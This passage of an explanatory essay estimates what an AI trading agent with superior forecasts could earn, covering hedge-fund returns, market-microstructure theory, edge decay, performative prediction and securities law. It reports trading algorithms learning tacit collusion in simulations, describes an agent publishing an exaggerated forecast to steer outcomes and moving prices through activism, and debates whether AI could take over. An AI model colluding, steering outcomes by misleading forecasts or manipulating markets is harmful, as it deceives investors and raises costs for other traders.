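| 2003 | $5.1 billion | $2.2 billion | 44% |
| 2008 | $5.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 152% |
| 2013 | $10 billion | $8.9 billion | 89% |
| 2018 | $10 billion | $7.6 billion | 76% |

Medallion started with $20 million. If it had reinvested everything at its reported returns, it would have had $78 trillion 31 years later, at the end of 2018. Its actual profits over that period add up to about $104.5 billion. Renaissance paid out most of the money and kept the fund at about $5 billion until 2009 and about $10 billion after that.

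Allowing for this, Guo and Liu put the compound return at 31.8% a year. Their figure assumes that the money Medallion paid out earned nothing afterward, so it understates what an investor could have earned. But it is a better guide than 66% to how fast the fund's profits could make its owners rich. The same method gives 24.8% for the nine years from 2010, and that figure would fall with each further year if the annual profit stayed the same.

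Renaissance has never published its reasons for the cap, but the most likely reason is limited capacity. The firm closed Medallion to outside money in 1993. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who commented on Cornell's paper, told Whyte that many funds with a good idea take in extra money and become less profitable, and that Medallion has been extremely disciplined in refusing it. Renaissance also runs two funds that are open to outsiders. In 2018 they gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. If Medallion's methods could have earned a similar return on the outsiders' money, the firm would have had a strong reason to use them in those funds.

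Medallion's average yearly profit also did not grow with its capital. It was $6.3 billion in 2007–09, when the fund had $5.2 billion, and $6.2 billion in 2010–12, when it had almost twice as much. The comparison is rough, because 2008 was unusually volatile and because, according to Zuckerman, the fund also borrowed heavily and cheaply to trade.

### The value of being first

Some traders compete over forecasts that reach less than a thousandth of a second ahead. When a price changes on one exchange, the first trader to react can trade at an outdated price on another. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) measured these races with London Stock Exchange records that included the losers' failed orders. A typical large British share had about one race a minute, and the winner often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths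 of a second.

Each race was worth very little, but together they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill extended the results to share markets around the world and estimated the total prize at about $5 billion a year. Guinn's machine that foresees prices five seconds ahead would win all of these races and find other trades that today's fastest firms can't. But it would still have to trade at the sizes on offer, which limit the yearly profit even from races that firms can win with near certainty.

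### What the largest trading firms make

Jane Street, a New York market maker, made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that this was a Wall Street record, 11% above the revenue of its nearest rival, JPMorgan Chase, and that Jane Street had only 3,500 employees. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record 40bn trading haul* puts the revenue of two competitors, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities, at about $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion.

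Revenue has risen further in 2026. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that Jane Street had made more than $40 billion between January and the middle of August, even after losing about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies, and part from bets on Asian shares. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports that Hudson River made $7.4 billion in net profit on $11.4 billion of revenue in the second quarter.

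Like Medallion, these firms need little capital relative to their earnings. Hudson River had roughly $20 billion of trading capital earlier in the year, according to Hedgeweek.

These revenues are a poor measure of profit from forecasting. Jane Street's figure for 2025 includes gains on long-term investments, such as its stakes in AI companies. Much of the rest is the spread that customers pay to trade immediately. But a better forecaster could keep more of that spread by avoiding trades in which the customer knows more.

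### A yearly estimate

The square-root law gives one estimate of what a dominant trader might earn. Trading on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange came to about $357 billion a day in April 2026. The totals below apply the formula to US shares and assume that the agent has the same edge in every share on every trading day, daily volatility is 2%, Y is 1, and closing positions costs nothing.

| Edge in every share, every day | Best order as a share of volume | Profit per year |
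| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 1.6% | $1.2 billion |
| 0.5% | 6.25% | $9.4 billion |
| 1% | 25% | $75 billion |
| 2% | 100% | $600 billion |

The third row is already very generous, since it assumes the agent can foresee a move half as large as a typical day's volatility in thousands of stocks at once. The last row assumes close to perfect foresight of the next day's prices, and the agent's orders would equal all present trading.

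Existing profits give a second estimate. Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities together took in about $64 billion in 2025. Adding Medallion's average profit from 2010 to 2018, about $7 billion a year, brings the total to $71 billion. Adding JPMorgan's trading revenue, about $36 billion, brings it to $107 billion. The speed races need no separate entry, because firms like these win them.

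Suppose a single agent took over all of this business, regulators allowed it, and everyone else kept trading as much as before. The agent would not get the part of the revenue that came from long-term investments or from services that only a bank can offer. It would earn more from better forecasts and from taking the profits of the many smaller firms left out of the sum. A reasonable guess is about $100 billion in a year like 2025 and perhaps $200 billion in one as volatile as 2026. This guess could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

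Losing $100 billion a year would be a small cost to the investors on the other side, about 0.06% of the value of the world's shares. The same sum would make the agent the richest trader in history within a few years. But it would not grow with the agent's account, so an account gaining 2% a day would soon need more than $100 billion a year to keep up that rate. An agent with $1 trillion would gain 10% a year from trading, and one with $10 trillion would gain 1%, which is less than it could expect from holding shares.

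## Why competition shrinks an edge without removing it

The estimate of about $100 billion a year assumes that everyone else keeps trading as before. But people who know they are dealing with a far better forecaster have a reason to stop trading, and rivals have a reason to copy it.

### When an offer is bad news

In the drug company example, a share will be worth $20 if the trial succeeds and $5 if it fails. Suppose an agent can predict the result with certainty, and the owner of a share knows this. If the agent offers $11, the owner can infer that the trial will succeed, because otherwise the agent wouldn't want the share. The owner should therefore refuse $11, and also $15 or $19. The owner might sell at $20, but then the agent would gain nothing.

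Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this, the no-trade theorem. It covers traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade they wanted for other reasons, such as insurance. New private information can't lead these traders to trade if their willingness to trade is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone accepts the deal, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

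The theorem holds even if each side has information that the other lacks. Milgrom and Stokey's example can be restated as a bet on the drug trial. Bob pays Alice $1 if the trial succeeds, and she pays him $1 if it fails. The evidence can take five values.

| Evidence | Chance of this evidence | Chance of success given it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
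| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Alice can tell only whether the evidence is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Bob can tell only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". If the evidence is 3, Alice calculates a 67% chance of success and Bob a 67% chance of failure, so both want to bet.

They change their minds if each thinks about why the other would accept. Bob would refuse if he saw a 1. So if Alice sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, the evidence must be 2, and Alice should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he sees "4 or 5", because Alice would accept only if it were 4. If Alice sees "3 or 4", she knows that Bob will accept only if the evidence is 3, and the bet is then even. Someone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn down an even bet, and Bob reasons the same way.

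Milgrom and Stokey concluded that a trader with new information is never "small", because any attempt to profit from the information puts it into the price. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their argument assumes what it should explain. If every trader can already calculate the correct price, the theory doesn't need to describe how information gets into prices.

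People trade enormous amounts every day, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. Dow and Gorton explain that economists introduced noise traders into their models to get around such results. Other people trade because they overrate their information. An agent's profits have to come from traders like these.

### Why some reward has to remain

If prices already reflected everything, nobody could profit from research. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect very little, and the first person to do some would profit. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market that settles between these extremes.

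A share in the model pays u = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying c for research, but nobody can observe ε. People who don't pay can still learn something from the price, because informed traders bid it up when θ is high. They can't learn θ exactly, because the number of shares on sale also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that few shares are available.

As more people buy the research, its value falls. Their orders put more of it into the price, where others can read it for free, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. People stop buying when the informed are no better off, after paying, than the uninformed. At that point

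Var(u | price)/Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

The left side compares the variance that remains for someone who sees only the price with the variance that remains for someone who has bought the research. The number a measures how much traders dislike risk.

Suppose the research costs $5,000 and a is 1/100,000 per dollar, which describes someone who would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $10,000. The right side is then e^0.1, or 1.105, so people who rely on the price face 10.5% more variance than people who buy the research. If AI cuts the cost of the research to $500, the difference falls to 1.0%. Below a certain cost everyone buys the research, so nobody has an edge.

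The amount of noise doesn't appear in the equation. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also attracts more informed traders, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. More noise trading therefore doesn't raise the reward for each informed trader.

As the research becomes more accurate, informed traders bet so heavily that the price reveals almost everything they know. The share of people who buy the research falls toward zero, and so does the amount of trading. If the research is perfect, the market has no equilibrium.

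This result depends on each informed trader being too small to affect the price. A single agent with exclusive information would limit its trading, as Kyle's insider does, and keep part of its advantage. Everyone in the model also has the same costs, so the reward only covers the cost of the research. An agent that could produce the $5,000 research for $500 would gain $4,500 each time, as long as few others could do the same.

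### Do the best forecasters end up with all the money?

Traders who forecast well should grow richer and have more influence on prices. Economists call this idea market selection. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, illustrate it with a market for two contracts, one of which pays $1 if event A happens and the other $1 if it doesn't. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth each period and divide it between the contracts in proportion to their own probabilities, as a Kelly bettor would. The price of the first contract is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth:

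q = Σ rᵢ pᵢ,

where rᵢ is trader i's share of all wealth and pᵢ is that trader's probability for A.

Suppose an event has a 60% probability in every period. One agent knows this and starts with 1% of the wealth, while everyone else believes the probability is 50%. The agent's share of the wealth grows at the rate D(truth||price), the same divergence that gave the Kelly bettor's growth rate.

| Agent's share of wealth | Price of A | Edge per contract | Growth per period | Typical time to get there |
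| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50.1 cents | 9.9 cents | 2.0% | – |
| 50% | 55.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 0.5% | 228 periods |
| 90% | 59.0 cents | 1.0 cent | 0.02% | 337 periods |
| 99% | 59.9 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.0002% | 456 periods |

The agent's forecasts are as good at the end as at the start, but it has almost nobody left to bet against. Total wealth in the model is constant, so an agent that starts with 1% of it can multiply its money at most a hundredfold.

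Accuracy isn't enough to win, however. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

log β − D(truth||belief),

where β measures patience and, in this example, equals the fraction of wealth saved each period. Traders whose index is below the highest one eventually lose practically everything. If the perfect forecaster in the table spends 4% of its wealth each period and the others spend 1%, its index is −0.041 and theirs is −0.030. The people with the worse forecasts end up with the money.

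*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved that among equally patient traders who choose their own savings, accurate forecasters prosper and inaccurate ones disappear. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome. In these economies, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

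Real markets are incomplete, so the result can fail. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a case in which optimists push the price of an asset so high that realistic investors prefer to spend their money now. That choice is sensible, but the realists save less and so gradually vanish from the market.

*Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?* (Song and Jain, 2022) applies the same kind of analysis to AI. Its model has ordinary investors and AI investors, who predict the future more accurately. The AI investors don't always win in the long run and may even die out, depending on the market's parameters. This fits the earlier results, but it is a weak reason to expect a good trading agent to fail, because an agent has no living costs and its owner could let it save more than almost any human investor.

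Selection can also make prices worse. *The Market Organism* shows that if nobody has the right probabilities, prices converge to those of the trader who is least wrong. Suppose the true probability is still 60%, and two equally rich traders believe 50% and 70%. The price starts at 60 cents, which is correct. By the divergence measure, 50% is slightly closer to the truth than 70%, so the first trader ends up with all the money and the price falls to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes how a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. A new agent with a better forecast could then profit.

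Besides losing counterparties who run out of money, the agent loses some who stop trading when they realize whom they are dealing with, and others who learn to infer its information from the price. But Blume and Easley report in a 2007 survey that uninformed traders don't disappear when informed traders have to pay for their information, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

People also keep bringing new savings to the market, since those who lost money last year still earn wages this year. If savers bring in $1 trillion of new money each year and lose 1% of it to the agent, the agent earns $10 billion a year indefinitely. But that income depends on how much they save, so it doesn't grow with the agent's wealth.

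### When rivals have the same forecast

So far one agent has been better than everyone else. If several traders have the same excellent forecast, they compete for the same mispriced shares. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, give the order that each of N perfectly informed traders places when they compete:

x = (v − p₀)/((N + 1)λ).

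This is the formula for the order of Kyle's insider, with N + 1 in place of 2. The table uses the earlier example of a share worth $55 when the market expects $50, and keeps λ, the price impact of each share, at $0.000025.

| Informed traders | Order of each | Average price | Expected profit of all together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | $52.50 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 66,667 | $53.33 | $222,000 |
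| 10 | 18,182 | $54.55 | $83,000 |
| 100 | 1,980 | $54.95 | $9,800 |

With a hundred traders, each expects to make about $98, and a trader who pays more than that for the forecast loses money. The profit never reaches zero, but the cost of producing the forecast limits how many traders can share it.

McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) gives evidence of this erosion in 97 characteristics that academics had found to predict share returns. Portfolios built on them earned 26% less after the original study period and 58% less after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month during the study period would then earn 0.74% until publication and 0.42% afterward.

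The first decline includes the effect of any patterns that were never real. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns stayed higher in shares that are hard to trade or unusually risky, where competitors would find it most expensive to remove an edge. The returns that remain after publication may therefore partly compensate investors for those costs and risks.

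Strategies published more recently seem to lose more of their edge. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the loss in Sharpe ratio grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication, so a strategy published in 2010 would on average lose 50 points more than one published in 2000. Faster copying could explain this, but so could researchers testing more rules and finding more false patterns.

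An agent can keep its methods secret, but its trades move prices in ways other traders can notice. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* gives the example of a clumsy seller who would normally push a share's price down by 1%. A trader who recognizes such sellers buys when the price is down 0.5% and waits for it to recover. Someone else notices the smaller dip and starts buying at 0.45%, which leaves less profit for the first trader.

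In the essay's example, a trader chooses between making $1 million a year with a 50% annual chance of being copied and making $500,000 a year with a 20% annual chance. If copying ends the profit, the first plan earns $2 million on average and the second $2.5 million. An agent might therefore make more in total by trading less than the market would allow.

An edge can shrink without anyone copying it if many traders already use similar models. AI agents mostly picked the same winners in the 2026 World Cup. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* quotes Dan Morillo, a former head of share-trading research at the hedge fund Citadel, who said in 2024 that "AI gives you the consensus" and that profits come from the differences. The Jakarta Post's *Investors can still outwit AI but only if they're unpredictable* (2026) reports that most of human fund managers'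 excess return came from the 29% of their behavior that AI could not predict.

### Crowded positions

Similar strategies can also fail together. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows enough to hold $500 million of shares. If the shares fall by 4%, the fund loses $20 million and holds $480 million of shares with $80 million of capital. To bring its holdings back to five times its capital, it has to sell $80 million of shares. Its sales push prices down further, and other funds with the same shares and similar debts then have to sell too.

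Capital Gains' main example is the "Quant Quake" of 2007. Funds had spread their money over several strategies to reduce risk, but many had chosen the same strategies and borrowed to invest in them. When some funds reduced their positions, the others lost money on strategies that had seemed unrelated. McLean and Pontiff found a milder version of this pattern, in which strategies' returns became more correlated with each other after publication. An agent that trained on earlier data would underestimate the risk of its strategies losing money together.

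Crowding also contributed to hedge-fund losses in October 2026. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds, which try to make money whether shares rise or fall, lost 2.48%, its worst October on record. The article attributes losses among share-trading funds partly to the unwinding of crowded bets on AI companies. It doesn't say that AI systems had chosen those bets. Funds were also cutting risk, and shares that had been rising fell back.

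Hedge funds lost more than 3% in a week in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. The article attributes the losses to the fall in AI-related shares and says funds reduced their borrowing. It doesn't mention crowding, so the losses are not good evidence for it.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Traders with the same forecast could earn more if they all traded less. In the table, two competing traders make about $111,000 each. If they split the lone insider's order of 100,000 shares, they would make $125,000 each. Each would then be tempted to buy more while the other held back, so people normally need an agreement to sustain this.

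Dou and colleagues tested whether algorithms would learn it on their own. They simulated a version of Kyle's market in which two or more algorithms know each asset's true value and trade a new asset every period. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible order in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

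At first the algorithms choose most orders at random. Later they almost always choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't communicate. Apart from these estimates, the only information they keep from the previous period is the asset's price and true value.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions, continuing each one until no algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. They measured profits on a scale where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Average profits were between the two at every level of noise trading, and were highest when noise was very low or very high.

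The algorithms reached these profits in different ways. When noise was low and many investors ignored short-term news, the last price showed fairly clearly how aggressively everyone had traded. The algorithms learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after a big one. If one algorithm traded more aggressively to earn more, it therefore set off a period of intense competition that reduced its own profits along with the others'.

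When noise was high, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error. When a large order loses a lot of money by bad luck, the algorithm gives that order a very low estimate and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate. If a large order makes money by good luck, the algorithm keeps using it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Luck affects the results of large orders more, so the algorithms reject too many of them, and all the algorithms benefit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

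Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behavior "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for the learning error, because the algorithms aren't responding to each other's restraint. But the first mechanism includes punishment, which economists usually use to explain how cartels work without a formal agreement. Both mechanisms, whatever they are called, made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others.

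The simulations took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, under conditions that never changed. A trading firm could train algorithms that long in a simulator, but real markets change much faster. Adding more algorithms also weakened the effect. Collusion can at most raise the traders' combined profit to what a single trader with the same information would earn. For the ten traders in the table, that would triple the total to $250,000, which noise trading still limits.

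### A temporary lead and a permanent one

How much an agent earns in total depends on how long its rivals take to catch up. A better forecasting model may give only a temporary lead if competitors can build or buy something similar. A lead based on private data can last longer. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management told Hedgeweek that his team had collected data for 20 years, and that some of it, such as records of its own trading costs, can't be bought. An agent that trades more than anyone else would keep adding to such records.

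Current AI systems seem to help more with carrying out ideas than with finding them. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that the systems' training data contain few or no examples of good research into new sources of profit, and very many bad ones. Better systems may overcome this weakness, but they won't give any firm a lead if every firm has them.

Suppose an agent could make $100 billion a year while it was far ahead. If rivals caught up completely after three years, it would have made $300 billion. With a permanent lead, its total profit would grow without limit, but only by $100 billion a year unless the rest of the market grew.

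## Changing the outcome instead of predicting it

So far, the agent has bet on events it doesn't influence, and its trades have changed only prices. But people react to forecasts, and an agent with money can also change the companies it bets on. It can then profit by causing a result instead of predicting it.

### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A website that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

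Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) quotes Morgenstern's example of a related problem, two people trying to predict each other. Sherlock Holmes takes the train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster train, so he gets off at a station on the way. If Moriarty foresees this, he will stop there too, so Holmes should go on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that unlimited foresight on both sides is a contradiction.

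Game theory, which Morgenstern later helped to found, solves this problem. If Holmes cares only about escaping and Moriarty only about catching him, each should pick a station by tossing a fair coin. Holmes then escapes half the time. Neither man can improve his chances against an opponent who tosses the coin properly, even if he knows the opponent's method and has superhuman intelligence. Unlike a forecast that names Holmes's station, a forecast of a 50% chance of escape stays correct after both men have read it.

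### A forecast that stays true

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price. If a forecaster publishes a price of P dollars, and the farmers believe it, the actual price will be

R(P) = 12 − 0.5P.

Without a forecast, the farmers would expect $10 and the price would be $7. If the forecaster publishes $7, they plant less and the price turns out to be $8.50. A forecast of $8.50 leads to a price of $7.75, but a forecast of $8 comes true, because 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8.

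Such a forecast exists whenever the price stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If prices are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, R(P) − P can't be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1. Because R(P) − P is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in that range, and at that point the forecast is correct. The philosopher Roger Buck later objected that the chain of reactions is endless, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem. The forecaster only has to find the point where the chain would stop, which doesn't require following it.

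Finding that point can be difficult. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the farmers only half believe it, the resulting price will be different. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when people in a market face uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

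Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding traffic, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. When everyone belongs to the second group and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster had no correct forecast to begin with. A trusted agent that predicts a run on a sound bank could therefore cause one.

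### Learning and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows that the most accurate forecast may not be an honest one. Suppose a strong company's new product has a 70% chance of success. Publishing a forecast moves this chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, perhaps because customers prefer products they expect to last.

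| Published forecast | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.186 |

A forecast of 75% is "performatively stable", meaning that the forecaster has no reason to change it after seeing the results. But a forecast of 83% gets the best Brier score. Although it overstates the chance by more than six points, the exaggeration makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to accuracy "steering", as opposed to learning.

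In practice, developers refit a model when its predictions stop matching the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the model's error function is well behaved and

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the model influences the data, γ how sharply the model's error rises away from the best fit, and β how strongly a change in the data moves the best fit. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The corresponding factor in the wheat example is one half. If the farmers reacted three times as strongly, so that R(P) = 20 − 1.5P, a forecast of $8 would still come true. But a forecaster who started at $7 and kept publishing the last price as the next forecast would see prices of $9.50, then $5.75, then $11.38, each further from $8.

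Someone who knows R can solve for the answer when there is only one price to forecast, but doing so for many quantities may take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the factor is slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by randomizing, as Holmes did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, because the event then happens half the time. Perdomo proved that a program that can observe enough results can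 always find forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however people react.

Such forecasts may be almost useless. In this example the forecaster always answers "about 50%", which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 0% instead would reduce the chance of the event to 1% and the expected score to 0.01.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that the number of trials needed to find a randomized solution grows roughly with the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the precision required. With earlier methods, it grew with a power of the precision. The difference matters because a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. An agent that wants to know how investors will react to its announcements has a similarly limited number of trials, and investors may also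 change their behavior between announcements.

An agent earns nothing just by making a correct public forecast. If it says a $50 share will be worth $40 next week and everyone believes it, the price falls to about $40 at once. The agent profits only if it sold short before speaking.

### Short sellers who publish their research

Activist short sellers look for companies that they think are overpriced or fraudulent, sell the shares short, and publish their evidence to bring the price down. A short seller who keeps quiet may have to pay lending fees for years before other investors notice the fraud, and a small fund can't push the price down by its own trading. Ljungqvist and Qian's *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016) describes how such funds get a company's own shareholders to sell by showing them the evidence.

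The profit is still limited to the size of the short position times the fall in price. In January 2023 the American short seller Hindenburg Research accused the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, of fraud. Adani denied it, but its companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within days. Hindenburg later reported that it had earned about $4.1 million from the trade through an investor it worked with, or about 4 cents for every $1,000 of lost value. A larger fund could have earned much more, but it would have needed people to take the other side of a larger bet before the report came out.

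An agent that could read every company's accounts might find many more such cases. But once traders knew how good its reports were, any sign that it was selling a company's shares would make them sell too, and the price would fall before the agent had built its position.

### Investors who change the company

Other activists buy shares and then press for changes, such as a new chief executive or the sale of a division. In the drug company example, the share costs $11 because the trial has a 40% chance of success. If an agent persuades the managers to adopt a better treatment plan that raises the chance to 70%, the share is worth $15.50. If the company has 10 million shares and the agent bought 5% of them at $11, the agent gains $2.25 million. The other shareholders gain $42.75 million without doing anything.

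If the agent tries to buy the whole company first, shareholders who know what it can do have a reason to refuse any offer below $15.50, just as they would refuse to sell to a trader who knew the result.

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) found that US hedge funds achieved at least part of what they asked for in about two thirds of their campaigns between 2001 and 2006. The target companies' share prices rose by about 7% more than expected around the announcement and did not fall back over the following year. Some of that rise may have come from other investors learning that an expert considered the shares cheap, rather than from an improvement in the company.

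Campaigns are also expensive. Gantchev's *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (2013) estimates that a campaign that reaches a contested shareholder vote costs $10.7 million on average. A fund that owns 6% of a $1 billion company earns $4.2 million if the share price rises 7%, less than half that cost. Gantchev found that costs consumed more than two thirds of activists' returns and left an average net return close to zero, although the best quarter of activists did better on these campaigns than on their other investments. An agent could do much of the research and drafting more cheaply than people, but it would still have to win over the other shareholders.

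### What the law allows

US and EU law let traders profit from better analysis of public information, however large their advantage. An agent may buy a company's shares after working out from published papers that its drug will succeed, but it generally may not trade on unpublished trial results that a researcher has leaked to it.

The United States and the EU define insider trading differently. US law grew mainly out of the ban on fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A trader usually breaks it by using important private information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer, or by trading on a tip that someone gave in breach of one. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is broader and covers anyone who trades on precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the price, if they know or should know that the information is of this kind.

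Insider trading rules mostly exempt an investor's own plans. The EU rules allow people to carry out their own decisions to buy or sell, so activists can start buying shares before they announce a campaign. But in the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares and wants to influence its management has to disclose this within five business days.

Manipulation means moving a price by deception or sham trading. It is illegal in both places to spread false news about a company or place orders meant to create a false impression of demand. A short seller can legally publish an honest negative opinion and profit when the price falls, but under the EU rules, anyone who comments on a share in the media while holding a position in it must disclose that position. So an agent that moves prices with true statements would often be acting legally, but one that exaggerates,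 like the forecaster who publishes 83%, may be committing fraud.

### Are long-term plans beyond the reach of intelligence?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that great intelligence may be of little use for changing the world if nobody can predict far ahead. They expect AI to surpass people at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. But company leaders have to choose strategies whose results take years to appear and depend on many other people. They think small uncertainties grow so much over those years that a sophisticated plan does little better than a simple rule of thumb. A firm with a human chief executive and AI advisers could then compete with a firm that AI runs entirely.

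Barak and Edelman use intelligence tests of Swedish men to argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, although these executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing speed were the key, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

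The same data also contain evidence against them. Chief executives scored 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest companies, 0.6 in medium-sized ones and 0.85 in the largest. If planning in large companies involves more people and longer periods, the scores rise with the difficulty of planning. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation for the low scores, that companies may accept less intelligence in exchange for qualities such as charisma. It concludes that a more intelligent planner may have a smaller advantage than people expect, but that nobody has shown the advantage to be close to zero.

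AI Impacts also points out that a planner can correct its course. In the pinball example, each bounce multiplied an error by about five. If an agent can nudge the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter of the intended path before every bounce, the error at the next disk is only about half a millimeter, no matter how many bounces came before. Similarly, a company can adjust its production every month instead of forecasting demand three years ahead.

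The agent can also choose plans that depend on things it can predict. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one kind of long-term strategy at which it greatly outperforms people, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind.

Their argument is also compatible with AI trading well. They list choosing shares to maximize next week's return as a short-term goal, and they expect AI to excel at such tasks. The limits on that trader come from prices and counterparties, not from how far ahead it plans.

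### Will AI forecast much better than people?

On their site, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan says he expects most human work will eventually consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider view behind these predictions, including the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough to keep AI safe.

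As of December 2026, the best bots have only matched professional forecasters, which doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. But the bots were far behind about a year earlier, and a tie alone can't show whether bots and professionals are near the limit of prediction or still far below it. If the bots stop improving near the human level while AI keeps advancing in other fields, irreducible uncertainty would be a good explanation. If they pull clearly ahead in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong.

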